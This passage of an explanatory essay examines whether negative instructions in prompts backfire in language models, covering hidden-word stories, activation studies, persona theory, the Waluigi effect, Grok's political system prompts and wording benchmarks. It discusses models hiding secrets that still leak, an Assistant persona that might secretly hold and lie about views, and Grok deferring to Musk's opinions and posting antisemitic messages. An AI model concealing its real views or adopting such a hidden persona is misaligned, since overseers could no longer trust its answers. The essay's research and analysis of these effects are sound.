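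GPT-5.4's 42% under the ordinary prohibition is even harder to interpret, because it is only about one standard deviation below chance by the stricter calculation. Its accuracy ranged from 0% for "bracket" to 100% for "entropy", but accuracy would vary widely between words even if the words had no influence. However, GPT-5.4 also scored 41% and 33% on the other two sets of words, and the three results together are about 2.5 standard deviations below chance, so the effect is probably real. GPT-5.4 may have applied the ban on hints broadly and avoided the whole theme.

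Holtzman and West told readers that the writers were hiding their words and that concealment leaves subtle traces. Some readers may have looked for signs of the word and others for signs of avoidance, which would lead them to opposite answers. When Holtzman and West explicitly told readers to look for conspicuous absences, accuracy under the broad prohibition rose from 25% to 60% for Opus 4.6 and from 30% to 70% for Grok 4. Accuracy stayed below 40% for Llama 4 and Sonnet 4.6.

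Someone who knows that a model received the broad prohibition can reverse the reader's answers and turn 25% accuracy into 75%. Otherwise, they can't tell whether to trust the answers or reverse them. Reversing the answers also requires candidate words to choose between. When readers had to name the word themselves, they succeeded in 45 of 210 attempts under the ordinary prohibition and 2 of 210 under the broad one.

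How much this matters depends on the purpose of the prohibition. A publisher who wants stories without violins will be happy with stories that avoid music altogether, and the broad prohibition works better for that. A company that wants to conceal something faces more risk, because even the absence of a topic can reveal the secret. Holtzman and West imagine a financial assistant that must not reveal its company's lack of capital and then uses phrases about running out of money in an unrelated report. They didn't test such cases. Their secrets were single words, their readers were all models, and the task was creative writing, which leaves unusually many choices open.

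### Moving the influence to another word

The decoy instruction gave the model something else to focus on. It worked almost completely for Llama 4. Readers found the real secret only 51% of the time, down from 79%, and found the decoy word 71% of the time. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Opus 4.6, accuracy on the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points, and the decoy also left detectable traces. Only Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear shift to the decoy.

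Holtzman and West argue that a story follows either the secret word or the decoy. Their evidence is that in 75 attempts to name a word, readers found the secret 12 times, the decoy 9 times and never both. This evidence is weak, because even if the two kinds of success were unrelated, there would be no overlap about one time in five.

A prompt with a decoy still names the forbidden word, so the decoy can at best offset that word's influence. If the writer can leave the word out, there is nothing to offset. A decoy is more useful when the model needs the secret information for another part of its task. The writer then needs to choose a decoy whose own influence is harmless. With "lighthouse" as the decoy for "patience", for example, the story may well be set by the sea.

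### "Don't think about aquariums"

Stories reveal an influence only if it reaches the text. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for it inside the model while keeping the text fixed. Lindsey works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and asked them to copy an ordinary sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The procedure was as follows:

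1. Record the model's activations, the numbers it computes at a given layer, just before it answers "Tell me about aquariums".
2. Subtract the average activations for 100 other words. The result is a direction that stands for aquariums in particular.
3. Have the model copy the sentence, with the instruction "Think about aquariums while you write the sentence" or the same instruction with "Don't".
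4. At each token of the copied sentence, measure how closely the activations line up with the aquarium direction.
5. Do the same for directions that stand for words the prompt never named, which gives a baseline.

About two thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1's layers, the aquarium direction was strongly active when Lindsey instructed the model to think about aquariums. It was much weaker when the instruction was not to think about them, but still slightly above the baseline. All nine Claude models that Lindsey tested, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, represented the concept more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, and most still represented it above the baseline in the second case.

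Older and less capable models tended to have a larger gap between the two instructions. In the Claude 3 models, the concept was still active in the last layer, where it could affect the next token directly, but in Opus 4.1 it had faded to the baseline by that layer. Lindsey suggests that the older models came closer to saying the word than the newer ones, which kept it silent.

The models' activity depended on what the user wanted, not just on the word "not". When Lindsey replaced the instruction with a remark such as "I don't often think about aquariums", the difference between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or disappeared. But promising a reward or punishment for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction.

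Naming the word is enough to explain the activity that remained under "don't think", although it resembles the white bear effect. As Lindsey points out, attention heads copy some information from earlier tokens regardless of the instruction. The remaining activity also doesn't appear in every model. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, repeated the task with 25 open models and found that "do not think about" brought the activity in most of them close to its level with no instruction.

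Ramnauth and Scassellati found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B with a different method. They trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from the model's activations. At the last token of the text, the classifiers detected a forbidden concept more easily than one the prompt had never mentioned. This difference was largest in layer 3 and shrank in later layers. When the researchers averaged over all tokens, the difference remained large in nearly every layer, but this result is less informative because the average apparently includes the tokens that spell out the forbidden word.

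Models routinely use ideas that they don't mention, so an active concept is not in itself a sign that a prohibition is failing. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) studied models that can produce both text and images. They took a model's activations at one token of a text and inserted them into a request for a picture, so that the model drew whatever those activations represented. When asked on which continent the biggest land animal lives, the models answered "Africa" without mentioning elephants, but the activations at the word "animal" produced a picture of an elephant. The researchers also repeated the copying task with an instruction to think about a bicycle, and in one model the activations at the word "the" in the copied sentence produced a picture of a bicycle. They did not test an instruction not to think about something.

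Copying a sentence leaves the model only one correct token at each step, so a faint trace of aquariums has almost no chance to change the text. In a story, the same trace might lead the model to choose a harbour over a railway station. Even if the trace fades by the last layer, attention heads at later tokens can still pick it up from the middle layers, so it may cause thematic leakage. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that forbidden concepts stayed detectable inside Llama-3.1-8B and also influenced replies that avoided the word, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other. A more direct test would be to remove the "violin" direction from a model's activations while it writes under the prohibition, then check whether readers can still tell which story was written with the violin prohibition.

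## Forbidding a stance: the case of "don't be woke"

A stance is harder to forbid than a word because no particular word or subject identifies it. A model can discuss rent control from the left, the right or neither side without naming a position. "Don't be woke" forbids a stance by using a label for it. The word "woke" began as African American slang for being alert to racial injustice, but many people now use it to criticise progressive views on race, gender and identity.

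Some people avoid such labels in prompts for a reason that has little to do with white bears. They worry about what the instruction implies, and their argument has four premises:

1. A contested label brings in the vocabulary and assumptions of the people who use it.
2. Forbidding something is evidence about who is speaking and what that person expected the model to do.
3. The model answers as a character that fits this evidence.
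4. That character has further traits that nobody asked for.

If all four hold, a model told not to be woke will overcorrect rather than become neutral. It will write like someone who complains about wokeness, and might sneer at universities when a user asks how to choose a chemistry degree. Priming predicts the opposite error, a backfire that makes the model sound more progressive.

### How woke a model is without the instruction

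A program can measure a model's baseline tendency to say "knife" by counting the word, but for a stance, the result depends on who judges the answers and how they ask the questions. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show any sign of political bias, according to *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026). By that estimate, "don't be woke" would have almost no bias to remove.

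*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions about other subjects. When they gave it no such statements, its answers were most similar to those it gave after the Democratic ones. A conservative could therefore find ChatGPT's default answers woke even if OpenAI's test detects no bias in them.

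In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B completed 84 open-ended political sentences, and every completion was neutral and covered several perspectives. The paper contrasts this with studies that find a left-wing lean by making models agree or disagree with statements, such as "the government should regulate corporations more", which rules out a balanced answer. So "don't be woke" could have a lot to suppress in a political quiz and very little in an ordinary conversation. Rana found that prohibitions on words mostly backfire when the baseline pull is low, but nobody knows whether the same is true of stances.

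### The label and the people who use it

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* points out that terminology and small changes in wording can shift the political leaning of a model's output. A label like "woke" might do this because it tends to appear alongside particular words and attitudes, which is Lakoff's point about frames.

The marketing of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence" and blamed a "woke mind virus" for the state of its rivals. Musk called it "BASED", slang for saying what you think regardless of who objects, and praised it for not equivocating when asked whether America is on stolen land. Grok answered "No", ChatGPT's short answer was "yes", and Gemini called the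 matter complex. Here "non-woke" describes a blunt manner as well as a political position. A model trained on such text could link the two and drop its caveats when someone wanted it to drop only its politics.

However, models' training data also includes dictionaries, news reports and academic articles that use the word, and other parts of the prompt affect which associations matter. In a long system prompt for a tax helpline, one mention of "woke" would compete with several pages about tax. The premise also applies to any mention of the label, so it gives no reason to think that forbidding wokeness is worse than discussing it.

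Many people call themselves right-wing, and political scientists use the term without meaning it as an insult, so "don't be right-wing" is not an exact counterpart to "don't be woke". "Don't be a bigot" may be closer, because hardly anyone accepts that label. "Don't be preachy" doesn't refer to a political camp, though people still use the word mostly to complain.

A prompt writer could forbid typical phrases instead of using the label. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) reports a similar attempt to change how AI companions wrote in Japanese. Their persona prompt listed nine forbidden expressions, which appeared in about 1% of utterances where the ban applied and 17.4% where it didn't. But the companions still used other sensory vocabulary about twice as often as the human participants. A ban on phrases such as "lived experience" might likewise remove those phrases and leave the political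 position unchanged.

### What a prohibition reveals about its author

Someone who writes "don't be woke" probably leans right. Suppose that right-leaning users are eight times as likely to write it as left-leaning users, and that the two groups are the same size. Then the probability that the writer leans right is 8/9, or about 89%. If both groups are equally likely to write "present the main views fairly", that instruction leaves the probability at 50%. "Don't be right-wing" is evidence that the writer leans left, while "don't be preachy" mainly shows that the writer is tired of moral advice.

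Chatbots sometimes adjust their answers to this kind of evidence. In the experiment with Republican and Democratic statements, ChatGPT adapted its answers on unrelated subjects to the politics those statements suggested. For example, it recommended going to church.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested this with scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. Each user revealed the identity in small talk, asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. The topics included abortion, Catalan independence and, as a control, pineapple on pizza. The chatbots' behavior differed greatly on the contested topics. Only Grok also adapted its answers on contentious subjects where the user had revealed no view, such as gun control.

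These users said who they were, which is stronger evidence than a single instruction. A chatbot could also infer something about the writer from an instruction and still change only what the instruction asks for. In a company's product, the person who wrote the system prompt isn't the user, so a model that adapts to the writer's politics may be adapting to the wrong person.

The instruction also implies that its author expected woke answers. This could lead the model to correct its usual answers, as the author wants. It could also lead the model to infer that woke answers are common in this setting, as a forum reader might from a rule against them.

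### From evidence to a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the most developed case for the premise that a model answers as a character. It argues that a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, because it has to predict what they would write. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how a chatbot behaves. Under this theory, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply.

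They warn that suppressing a trait could therefore have an unwanted effect. If developers train a chatbot not to claim moral status, for example, the model may represent the Assistant as believing it has such status and lying about it. By analogy, a model told not to be woke might write as someone who is hiding progressive views. The original argument instead predicts an opponent of wokeness, and the theory does not determine which character a short instruction would produce.

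*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for such characters inside three open models. The researchers used system prompts to make each model play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and recorded its average activations for each role. The roles differed mainly in how similar they were to the default Assistant. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the Assistant, the models became more likely to take on other identities.

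But without that push, the models usually played roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer, while still describing themselves as AI. "Don't be woke" is a much weaker instruction than "you are a lawyer", and may adjust the Assistant's answers without producing a different character.

Another part of the persona theory counts against the argument. A model trained to write insecure code can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, but this doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that writing bad code on request is evidence of obedience rather than malice. Similarly, an assistant that leaves out progressive opinions because someone asked it to has shown only that it follows instructions.

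The closest published test of "don't be [label]" concerns a chatbot's identity. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two chatbot names after each. Accessed through OpenAI's API with no system prompt identifying it, GPT-4o favoured "GPT" over "Claude" in 51% of its choices, about what chance would produce. This rose to 91% when the system prompt said "You are ChatGPT" and fell to 0.4% when the prompt instead identified GPT-4o as Claude.

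Lehr and colleagues also ran six experiments with negated identities, such as "You are not ChatGPT". This prompt didn't produce the preference as well as "You are ChatGPT" did, and it often made the model favour the other chatbot more strongly. So naming ChatGPT wasn't enough to produce the preference, and the models didn't adopt the identity that the prompt denied.

That result doesn't mean "don't be woke" would make a model neutral. The word task offered only two names, so a model that moved away from ChatGPT had to move towards its rival. If a model treats American politics as a contest between two camps, "not woke" could likewise move it towards the anti-woke camp. With an open question, the model could also give a balanced answer, which the word task didn't allow.

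Lehr and colleagues also tried adding instructions to be neutral and unbiased. Gemini 2.0 Flash still favoured whichever chatbot the prompt had identified it as, as strongly as before. A direct request for neutrality can therefore fail when another part of the prompt gives the model an identity.

### Traits nobody asked for

*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a character can bring unrelated habits with it. The researchers trained models on stories in which a helpful character and a less helpful one reacted differently when someone was rude to them. In one version, the characters started talking like pirates or in Shakespearean English. By default, the models adopted mainly the helpful character's habit. But when a system prompt gave the model a sarcastic persona, it tended to adopt the habit of the sarcastic character from the stories, even though that habit had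 nothing to do with sarcasm.

The researchers created that link through training and then described the persona directly. A prohibition describes a character much less clearly. But many traits are already linked in ordinary text, and Lu and colleagues found signs of this in their role experiments. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among hundreds of role vectors. So traits don't all vary independently across roles, and a prompt that changes one trait may change others too.

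Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits. Traits typical of the Assistant, such as conscientious, methodical and calm, were at one end of the main dimension, and traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter were at the other. If "don't be preachy" moves a model along that dimension, it could make the model flippant as well as less moralising. But the dimensions found for roles explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary conversations. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and the wording, which a change of character may not affect.

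Political traits also don't always change together. Someone can want lower taxes and easier access to abortion, and models' training data includes plenty of text by such people.

### The Waluigi argument

Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, makes a related argument in which the unwanted character is the one the prompt tried to exclude. The effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo games. Nardo's definition is that after developers train a model to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to make the model show the exact opposite.

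In Nardo's main example, a prompt contains a dialogue in which a character called Bob agrees that croissants are terrible. Bob might really hate croissants, or he might secretly love them and live under a government that bans them. The model has to allow for both. Nardo gives three reasons why the secret lover of croissants is a serious possibility:

- Rules usually exist where people break them. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants makes a reader expect discussions of pink elephants.
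- Describing a character takes a lot of information, but once that is done, describing the opposite takes very little more.
- Stories often pair a hero with an opposite.

Applied to "don't be woke", this predicts that the model will become more woke or be easy to make more woke, whereas the argument about the speaker's politics predicts that it will become anti-woke. Evidence for one prediction therefore doesn't support the other.

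The forum example confuses differences between forums with the effect of a rule on one forum. Forums with a rule against pink elephants probably have more posts about them than other forums, because moderators write rules in response to problems. But the rule may still reduce such posts on that forum. A model trained only to predict text could learn that forums with the rule have more of these posts, and so predict more pink elephants after a rule against them. Instruction training adds many examples of a rule followed by a compliant answer. That is presumably why an instruction to avoid a topic reduced GPT-4's mentions of it in the Pink Elephant test.

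A character that is easy to describe also isn't necessarily likely to appear. A user may need only a few extra words to get a pro-croissant Bob, but the model might never produce him without them. Nardo's definition concerns how easily someone can bring out the opposite character, whereas a company that writes "don't be woke" mostly cares how the model behaves when nobody is trying to do that.

Nardo also conjectures that the longer a conversation lasts, the more likely the model is to become the unwanted character and stay that way. One rude remark rules out a character who is always polite, but a polite remark doesn't rule out a rude character who is pretending. A small calculation shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. Let $w$ be the initial probability that the character is a Waluigi, and $r$ the chance that a Waluigi reveals itself in any one reply. If it hasn't done so after $n$ replies,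 the odds that it is a Waluigi are

$$\frac{w}{1-w}(1-r)^n$$

With $w$ at 10% and $r$ at 5%, fifty polite replies reduce the probability of a Waluigi from 10% to under 1%. The chance that the Waluigi ever appears is at most 10%, however long the conversation lasts. It can be higher only if the model doesn't update this way, for instance because it sometimes makes a rude remark by accident and then continues in the same tone.

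Nardo's main evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which sometimes turned hostile. In the examples Nardo had seen, it never became friendly again. Users mostly shared the strangest conversations, so these examples can't show how often the chatbot recovered or stayed polite. They do fit the idea that a model tends to continue in a tone it has already used.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, later gave the Waluigi effect a mathematical form. They treat a model as a combination of several "agents", each with its own probabilities for what comes next. The model's probability for an outcome $o$ is a weighted geometric average of theirs:

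$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

The weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1, and $Z$ makes the probabilities do so too. Under this rule, the model's odds of a polite reply over a rude one are the weighted geometric average of the agents' odds. Suppose the model consists of two agents with equal weight and its odds are 9 to 1. If one agent has odds of 99 to 1, the other's must be $9^2/99$, or about 0.8 to 1, so the second agent is slightly more likely to be rude than polite.

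When the behaviour of the whole model is fixed, a very polite part can require a rude part to balance it. The model in this example is still polite nine times out of ten. But an instruction is meant to change the whole model's behaviour, and the averaging rule alone doesn't determine whether the instruction will make the model more polite or less.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, in their framework, bringing out the bad character and then suppressing it reduces misbehaviour more than only strengthening the good one. The proof is about small changes to probability distributions, and it doesn't establish that a sentence such as "don't be woke" produces those changes. If it did, the result would support naming an unwanted stance in order to forbid it.

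### Grok's political instructions

People often cite Grok when they argue about political instructions, because xAI has repeatedly changed Grok's system prompt and published many of the changes. Most of the best-known lines contain "not", but few of them forbid a stance.

| Line in Grok's instructions, 2025 | What it does |
|---|---|
| "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" | Permits a kind of claim |
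| "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | Describes a character |
| "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" | Gives the model an assumption |
| "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media" | Limits reliance on a source |
| "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" | Forbids a basis for answers |

xAI added the line about not shying away in early July 2025, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. To shy away from something is to avoid it, so the line forbids avoidance. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, notes a condition, which was that such claims had to be substantiated. The line therefore gives Grok permission to make politically incorrect claims if it can support them.

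If Grok then made more politically incorrect claims, it would have been doing what the instruction allowed. The instruction would have backfired if mentioning political correctness had made Grok more cautious. Grok posted antisemitic messages soon after the change, and people have proposed several causes. Whichever is right, the episode is weak evidence about prohibitions, because the instruction didn't prohibit politically incorrect claims.

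Willison found the line about offending people in xAI's account of the July incident, although it was missing from the system prompts the company had published. Its grammar is similar to that of "don't be woke", but it tells the model what sort of character to be, so it tests the premise about unwanted traits more directly. However, xAI used it alongside other instructions, and the published accounts don't isolate its effect.

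The New York Times measured how Grok's instructions affected its political answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that journalists asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using the system prompts that xAI had given it at different times. By July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData (2025). heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* gives the same account, while The Decoder writes only that the social answers still leaned left.

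The test included the version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses, which lacked the company's editorial instructions and was therefore close to a silence condition. This version gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, so the instructions probably caused much of the political slant.

If the new instructions had simply made Grok play a typical American conservative, its answers on abortion and discrimination should have moved right too. Instead, the instructions seem to have changed some political opinions without changing the whole set. The test doesn't show which line caused which shift, because the prompts differed in several ways. Some of the smaller shifts could be chance variation between answers.

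xAI added a genuine prohibition later that month. According to the company, Grok 4 responded to "What do you think?" by searching for what xAI or Musk had said, to match the company's views. The new line required answers based on Grok's own "independent analysis" and ruled out the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI and earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) also quotes the next sentence, which called for a "reasoned perspective" instead.

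Unlike "don't be woke", this instruction forbids a particular basis for answers and names something Grok was already using. xAI could therefore check whether Grok still searched for Musk's posts, and mentioning Musk was less likely to introduce a new idea. But Grok could stop searching for Musk's opinions and still give answers that agree with them. Without a comparison of answers before and after the change, this example also doesn't show that the prohibition worked.

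### Instructions not to discriminate

Experiments on discrimination provide better evidence that an instruction can restrain an attitude. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Anthropic's models questions that invited stereotypes. In some versions, they added a request to make sure the answer was unbiased and didn't rely on stereotypes. Although the request named stereotypes, it reduced stereotyped answers in models with 22 billion parameters or more, and it generally worked better in larger ones.

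In the same paper, Ganguli and colleagues also found that the request could overcorrect for bias. One test asked whether to admit a student to a law course and varied only the student's race. With no instruction, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, favoured white students over Black students by about 3 percentage points. When they added the request and asked the model to reason first, it favoured Black students by about 7 points.

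*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2 on decisions such as whether to approve a loan, varying the person's age, race and gender. By default, the model tended to favour women and non-white people. Adding that discrimination was illegal, or that the model should ignore demographic information, brought these differences much closer to zero. A request not to discriminate could support the argument about character if it made a model answer like a supporter of affirmative action, but these prompts had the opposite effect.

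So instructions against discrimination increased favourable treatment of Black people in one experiment and reduced it in another. If such an instruction always made the model adopt the same political character, the effects should have been in the same direction. But the models and tasks differed, and asking the model to reason in the law school test may have contributed to the overshoot.

These successes also don't transfer reliably to realistic prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen job applicants. Instructions against bias worked in simple versions of the task. With realistic details added, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to be highly selective, the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to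 12 percentage points.

The extra details may have weakened the instruction, much as additional rules lowered compliance in Vasileva's experiments. They may also have introduced a preference that wasn't there in the simpler prompts, since companies often write about diversity when they describe their culture. Comparing the same realistic prompts with and without the instruction would help show whether the prohibition was weak or overshot. Karvonen and Marks got more reliable results by removing the directions that represented race and gender from the models' internal activations, which usually reduced the gap to less than 1 point.

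"Don't discriminate" is easier to test and probably easier to follow than "don't be woke". A researcher can change the name on a job application and check whether the decision stays the same. No equivalent change would show whether an essay about slavery is woke, and people who want less wokeness would disagree about which sentences to remove.

### A direct test of "don't be woke"

No published experiment seems to have compared "don't be [label]" with silence, a plain mention and a positive description of the wanted answer. Such a test would be cheap. Researchers could add one of the following sentences to an otherwise identical system prompt:

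| Condition | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Silence | None |
| Plain mention | The word "woke" has four letters. |
| Complaint | Some users find chatbots woke. |
| Speaker's politics | The user votes Republican. |
| Prohibition | Don't be woke. |
| Mirror image | Don't be right-wing. |
| Irrelevant prohibition | Don't be long-winded. |
| Positive phrasing | Present the main views fairly. |

Comparing the plain mention with the complaint would help separate the effect of the label's associations from the effect of what a complaint implies. If the prohibition had the same effect as information about the user's politics, the model could be adapting to the user. Repeating the test with "preachy" would show whether the results depend on political labels.

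The questions should mostly be open-ended, as in *The Neutral Mask*, so that a balanced answer is possible. Some should be unrelated to race or gender, such as questions about gun control, choosing a degree or planning a weekend, because these would reveal traits that nobody asked for.

Someone then has to score the answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a scale from 1 (as left-wing as a left-wing sample text) to 5 (as right-wing as a right-wing sample text), with 3 for balance. A language model can apply this scale to thousands of answers, but the answers it rates as balanced may not seem balanced to the public. The researcher Hall says in an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business that AI can't yet predict accurately how users will perceive political slant. People from both parties should therefore rate at least a sample of the answers without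 knowing which instruction produced them.

The explanations make different predictions:

| What the model does after "Don't be woke" | Political score compared with silence | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the label's associations | No clear direction | More talk of identity politics |
| Answers as a hidden sympathiser | Further left | Possible sudden reversals in long conversations |
| Answers as an opponent of wokeness | Right of centre | Blunter tone and changed answers on unrelated subjects |
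| Follows the instruction | Closer to the centre if it began on the left | Few or none |

An average score could hide changes in the answers, because it would stay the same if half of them moved one point left and half moved one point right. Researchers should therefore also report how many answers moved in each direction, as the New York Times did for Grok.

They would also need many different questions. Suppose the effect of "Don't be woke" varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With 100 questions, and enough answers to each to average out random variation, the standard error would be $0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$ points, so the test could detect an average shift of about 0.1 points. With ten questions, it would miss anything much smaller than 0.3 points, however many answers they collected.

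## Whether positive phrasing works better, and why

Companies that make language models recommend replacing a prohibition with a statement of what the model should do. The advice is sensible, but their guides include no experiments to support it. A rewrite usually makes several changes at once, such as dropping the forbidden word, describing the wanted output and simplifying the sentence, so when the new prompt works better, its writer doesn't know which change helped.

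### What the companies recommend

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do". The guide has no date but covers Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026. On an undated help page, OpenAI advises, "Instead of just saying what not to do, say what to do instead", which is slightly weaker because "just" leaves room for doing both.

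Google's white paper *Prompt Engineering* (February 2025) recommends instructions over constraints. It mentions "growing research" in favour of positive instructions but cites none of it there. Google Cloud's guide to Gemini 3, a family of models from late 2025, warns that a broad prohibition such as "do not infer" can make the model stop doing basic logic and arithmetic.

All four guides give an example.

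| Discouraged instruction | Suggested replacement | Does the replacement still forbid something by name? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use markdown in your response | Write smoothly flowing prose paragraphs | No |
| Do not ask for a username or password | Refrain from asking for personal details such as a username or password, and refer the user to a help page | Yes |
| Do not list video game names | Only discuss the console, its maker, the year and total sales | No |
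| Do not infer | Calculate and deduce strictly from the provided text, and do not introduce external information | Yes |

OpenAI's replacement keeps the prohibition and adds something to do instead. Google Cloud's replacement swaps a vague prohibition for a more precise one. The rewrite in Google's white paper is much stricter than the original, because it limits the output to four facts, which rules out prices and controllers. Any of these changes could improve the output for reasons unrelated to positive wording.

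Google's *Prompt design strategies*, in a version from about 2025, also recommends showing the model good examples instead of bad ones. Its example of a bad prompt tells the model not to end haikus with a question, then shows a haiku that ends with one. The sample haiku may do more harm than the word "don't", since models tend to copy examples. A 2026 Japanese version, *プロンプト設計戦略*, no longer contains this advice.

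The companies also use many prohibitions. Shortly after advising against them, Anthropic offers a sample prompt that includes "DO NOT use ordered lists" and "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points". OpenAI's 2026 guide, *Using GPT-6*, has a prompt against stock phrases that lists "delve", "foster" and "leverage". Google Cloud provides a prompt template with separate spaces for "Dos" and "Don'ts". These companies can test prompts on a large scale, so their use of prohibitions is weak evidence that prohibitions are useful, although they may not have compared these prompts with positive versions.

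*The Pink Elephant Problem* (Liang, 2025), a blog post for a company that sells prompt-testing software, gives the popular version of the advice. It cites Anthropic's guide, Wegner's theory of thought suppression and several Reddit posts, which Liang acknowledges are only anecdotes. In one post, a coding assistant kept saving new versions of files, and the user had more success after replacing "do not make new versions" with "Make all possible updates in current files whenever possible". The new instruction doesn't mention new versions, but unlike the old one, it also specifies where the assistant should put its changes.

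### Three possible advantages

A positive instruction could work better because it keeps the forbidden item out of the prompt, gives the model a goal, or is easier to parse. Comparing four versions of an instruction about bullet points would help separate these explanations.

| Instruction | Names bullet points | Gives a goal | Uses a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write in paragraphs. | No | Yes | No |
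| Do not write in anything other than paragraphs. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write in paragraphs. Do not use bullet points. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do not use bullet points. | Yes | No | Yes |

If negatives are hard to parse, "Write in paragraphs" should work better than "Do not write in anything other than paragraphs". If naming bullet points makes them more likely, adding "Do not use bullet points" to "Write in paragraphs" should make the results worse. If the model mainly needs a goal, any version that mentions paragraphs should work better than "Do not use bullet points" alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* specifically recommends giving goals, advising developers to "describe what good looks like".

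The explanations lead to different advice. If naming the forbidden item makes it more likely, the writer should remove it from the whole prompt, including the examples. If the model lacks a goal, the writer can keep the prohibition and add what to do instead. If negatives are hard to parse, a clearer sentence may be enough.

### One word count in ten wordings

The experiments in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* come closest to isolating the effect of grammar. The researchers built a test suite called WISE from 100 short requests, each with a required answer length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They tested up to thirteen models from seven companies and collected three answers for every combination of model, request and wording. A program counted the words in each answer, including any headings.

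The main results cover eleven models. They exclude two Gemini models because their saved answers were about three words long whatever length the prompt requested, possibly because of an extraction error. The table combines two rounds of the experiment. The plain positive instruction scored 49.5% in the first and 49.2% in the second, so the rounds are comparable.

| Instruction (N is the required number) | Answers with the right length |
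|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 36.9% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | 34.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |
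| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | 25.2% |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% |

All ten instructions state the wanted number, and none mentions a particular unwanted one. The task is therefore the same each time, and the prompt can't prime the model with a forbidden item. This makes WISE a good test of wording, but not of whether "don't mention elephants" makes a model more likely to mention elephants.

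Negatives alone don't explain the results. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" contains two negatives, "not" and "fail", and did as well as the positive instruction. The scores instead follow how each instruction states the length. The three instructions that contain "exactly N words" scored 47% to 50%, the four that end in "N words" without "exactly" scored 34% to 41%, and the three that end in the bare number scored 19% to 29%. Models have probably seen "exactly N words" in many training examples, which may make it easier to follow. But this pattern is visible only in hindsight, and the ten sentences also differ in other ways.

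A further test with nine models supports the idea that aspects of wording other than negation matter. The plain positive instruction scored 54.9%, and a longer positive one scored 48.2%. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", also positive, scored 36.7%, little better than the 33.8% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N". So most of the drop in score that seemed to come from "avoid" could come from putting the number at the end.

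The averages can be misleading because results varied widely by model and wording. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right length in 80.7% of answers with the plain positive instruction and 83.0% with the "avoid" instruction, but only 35.7% with the positive instruction that ended in the number. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 49.3% of answers with the plain positive instruction and only 5.0% with the "avoid" instruction.

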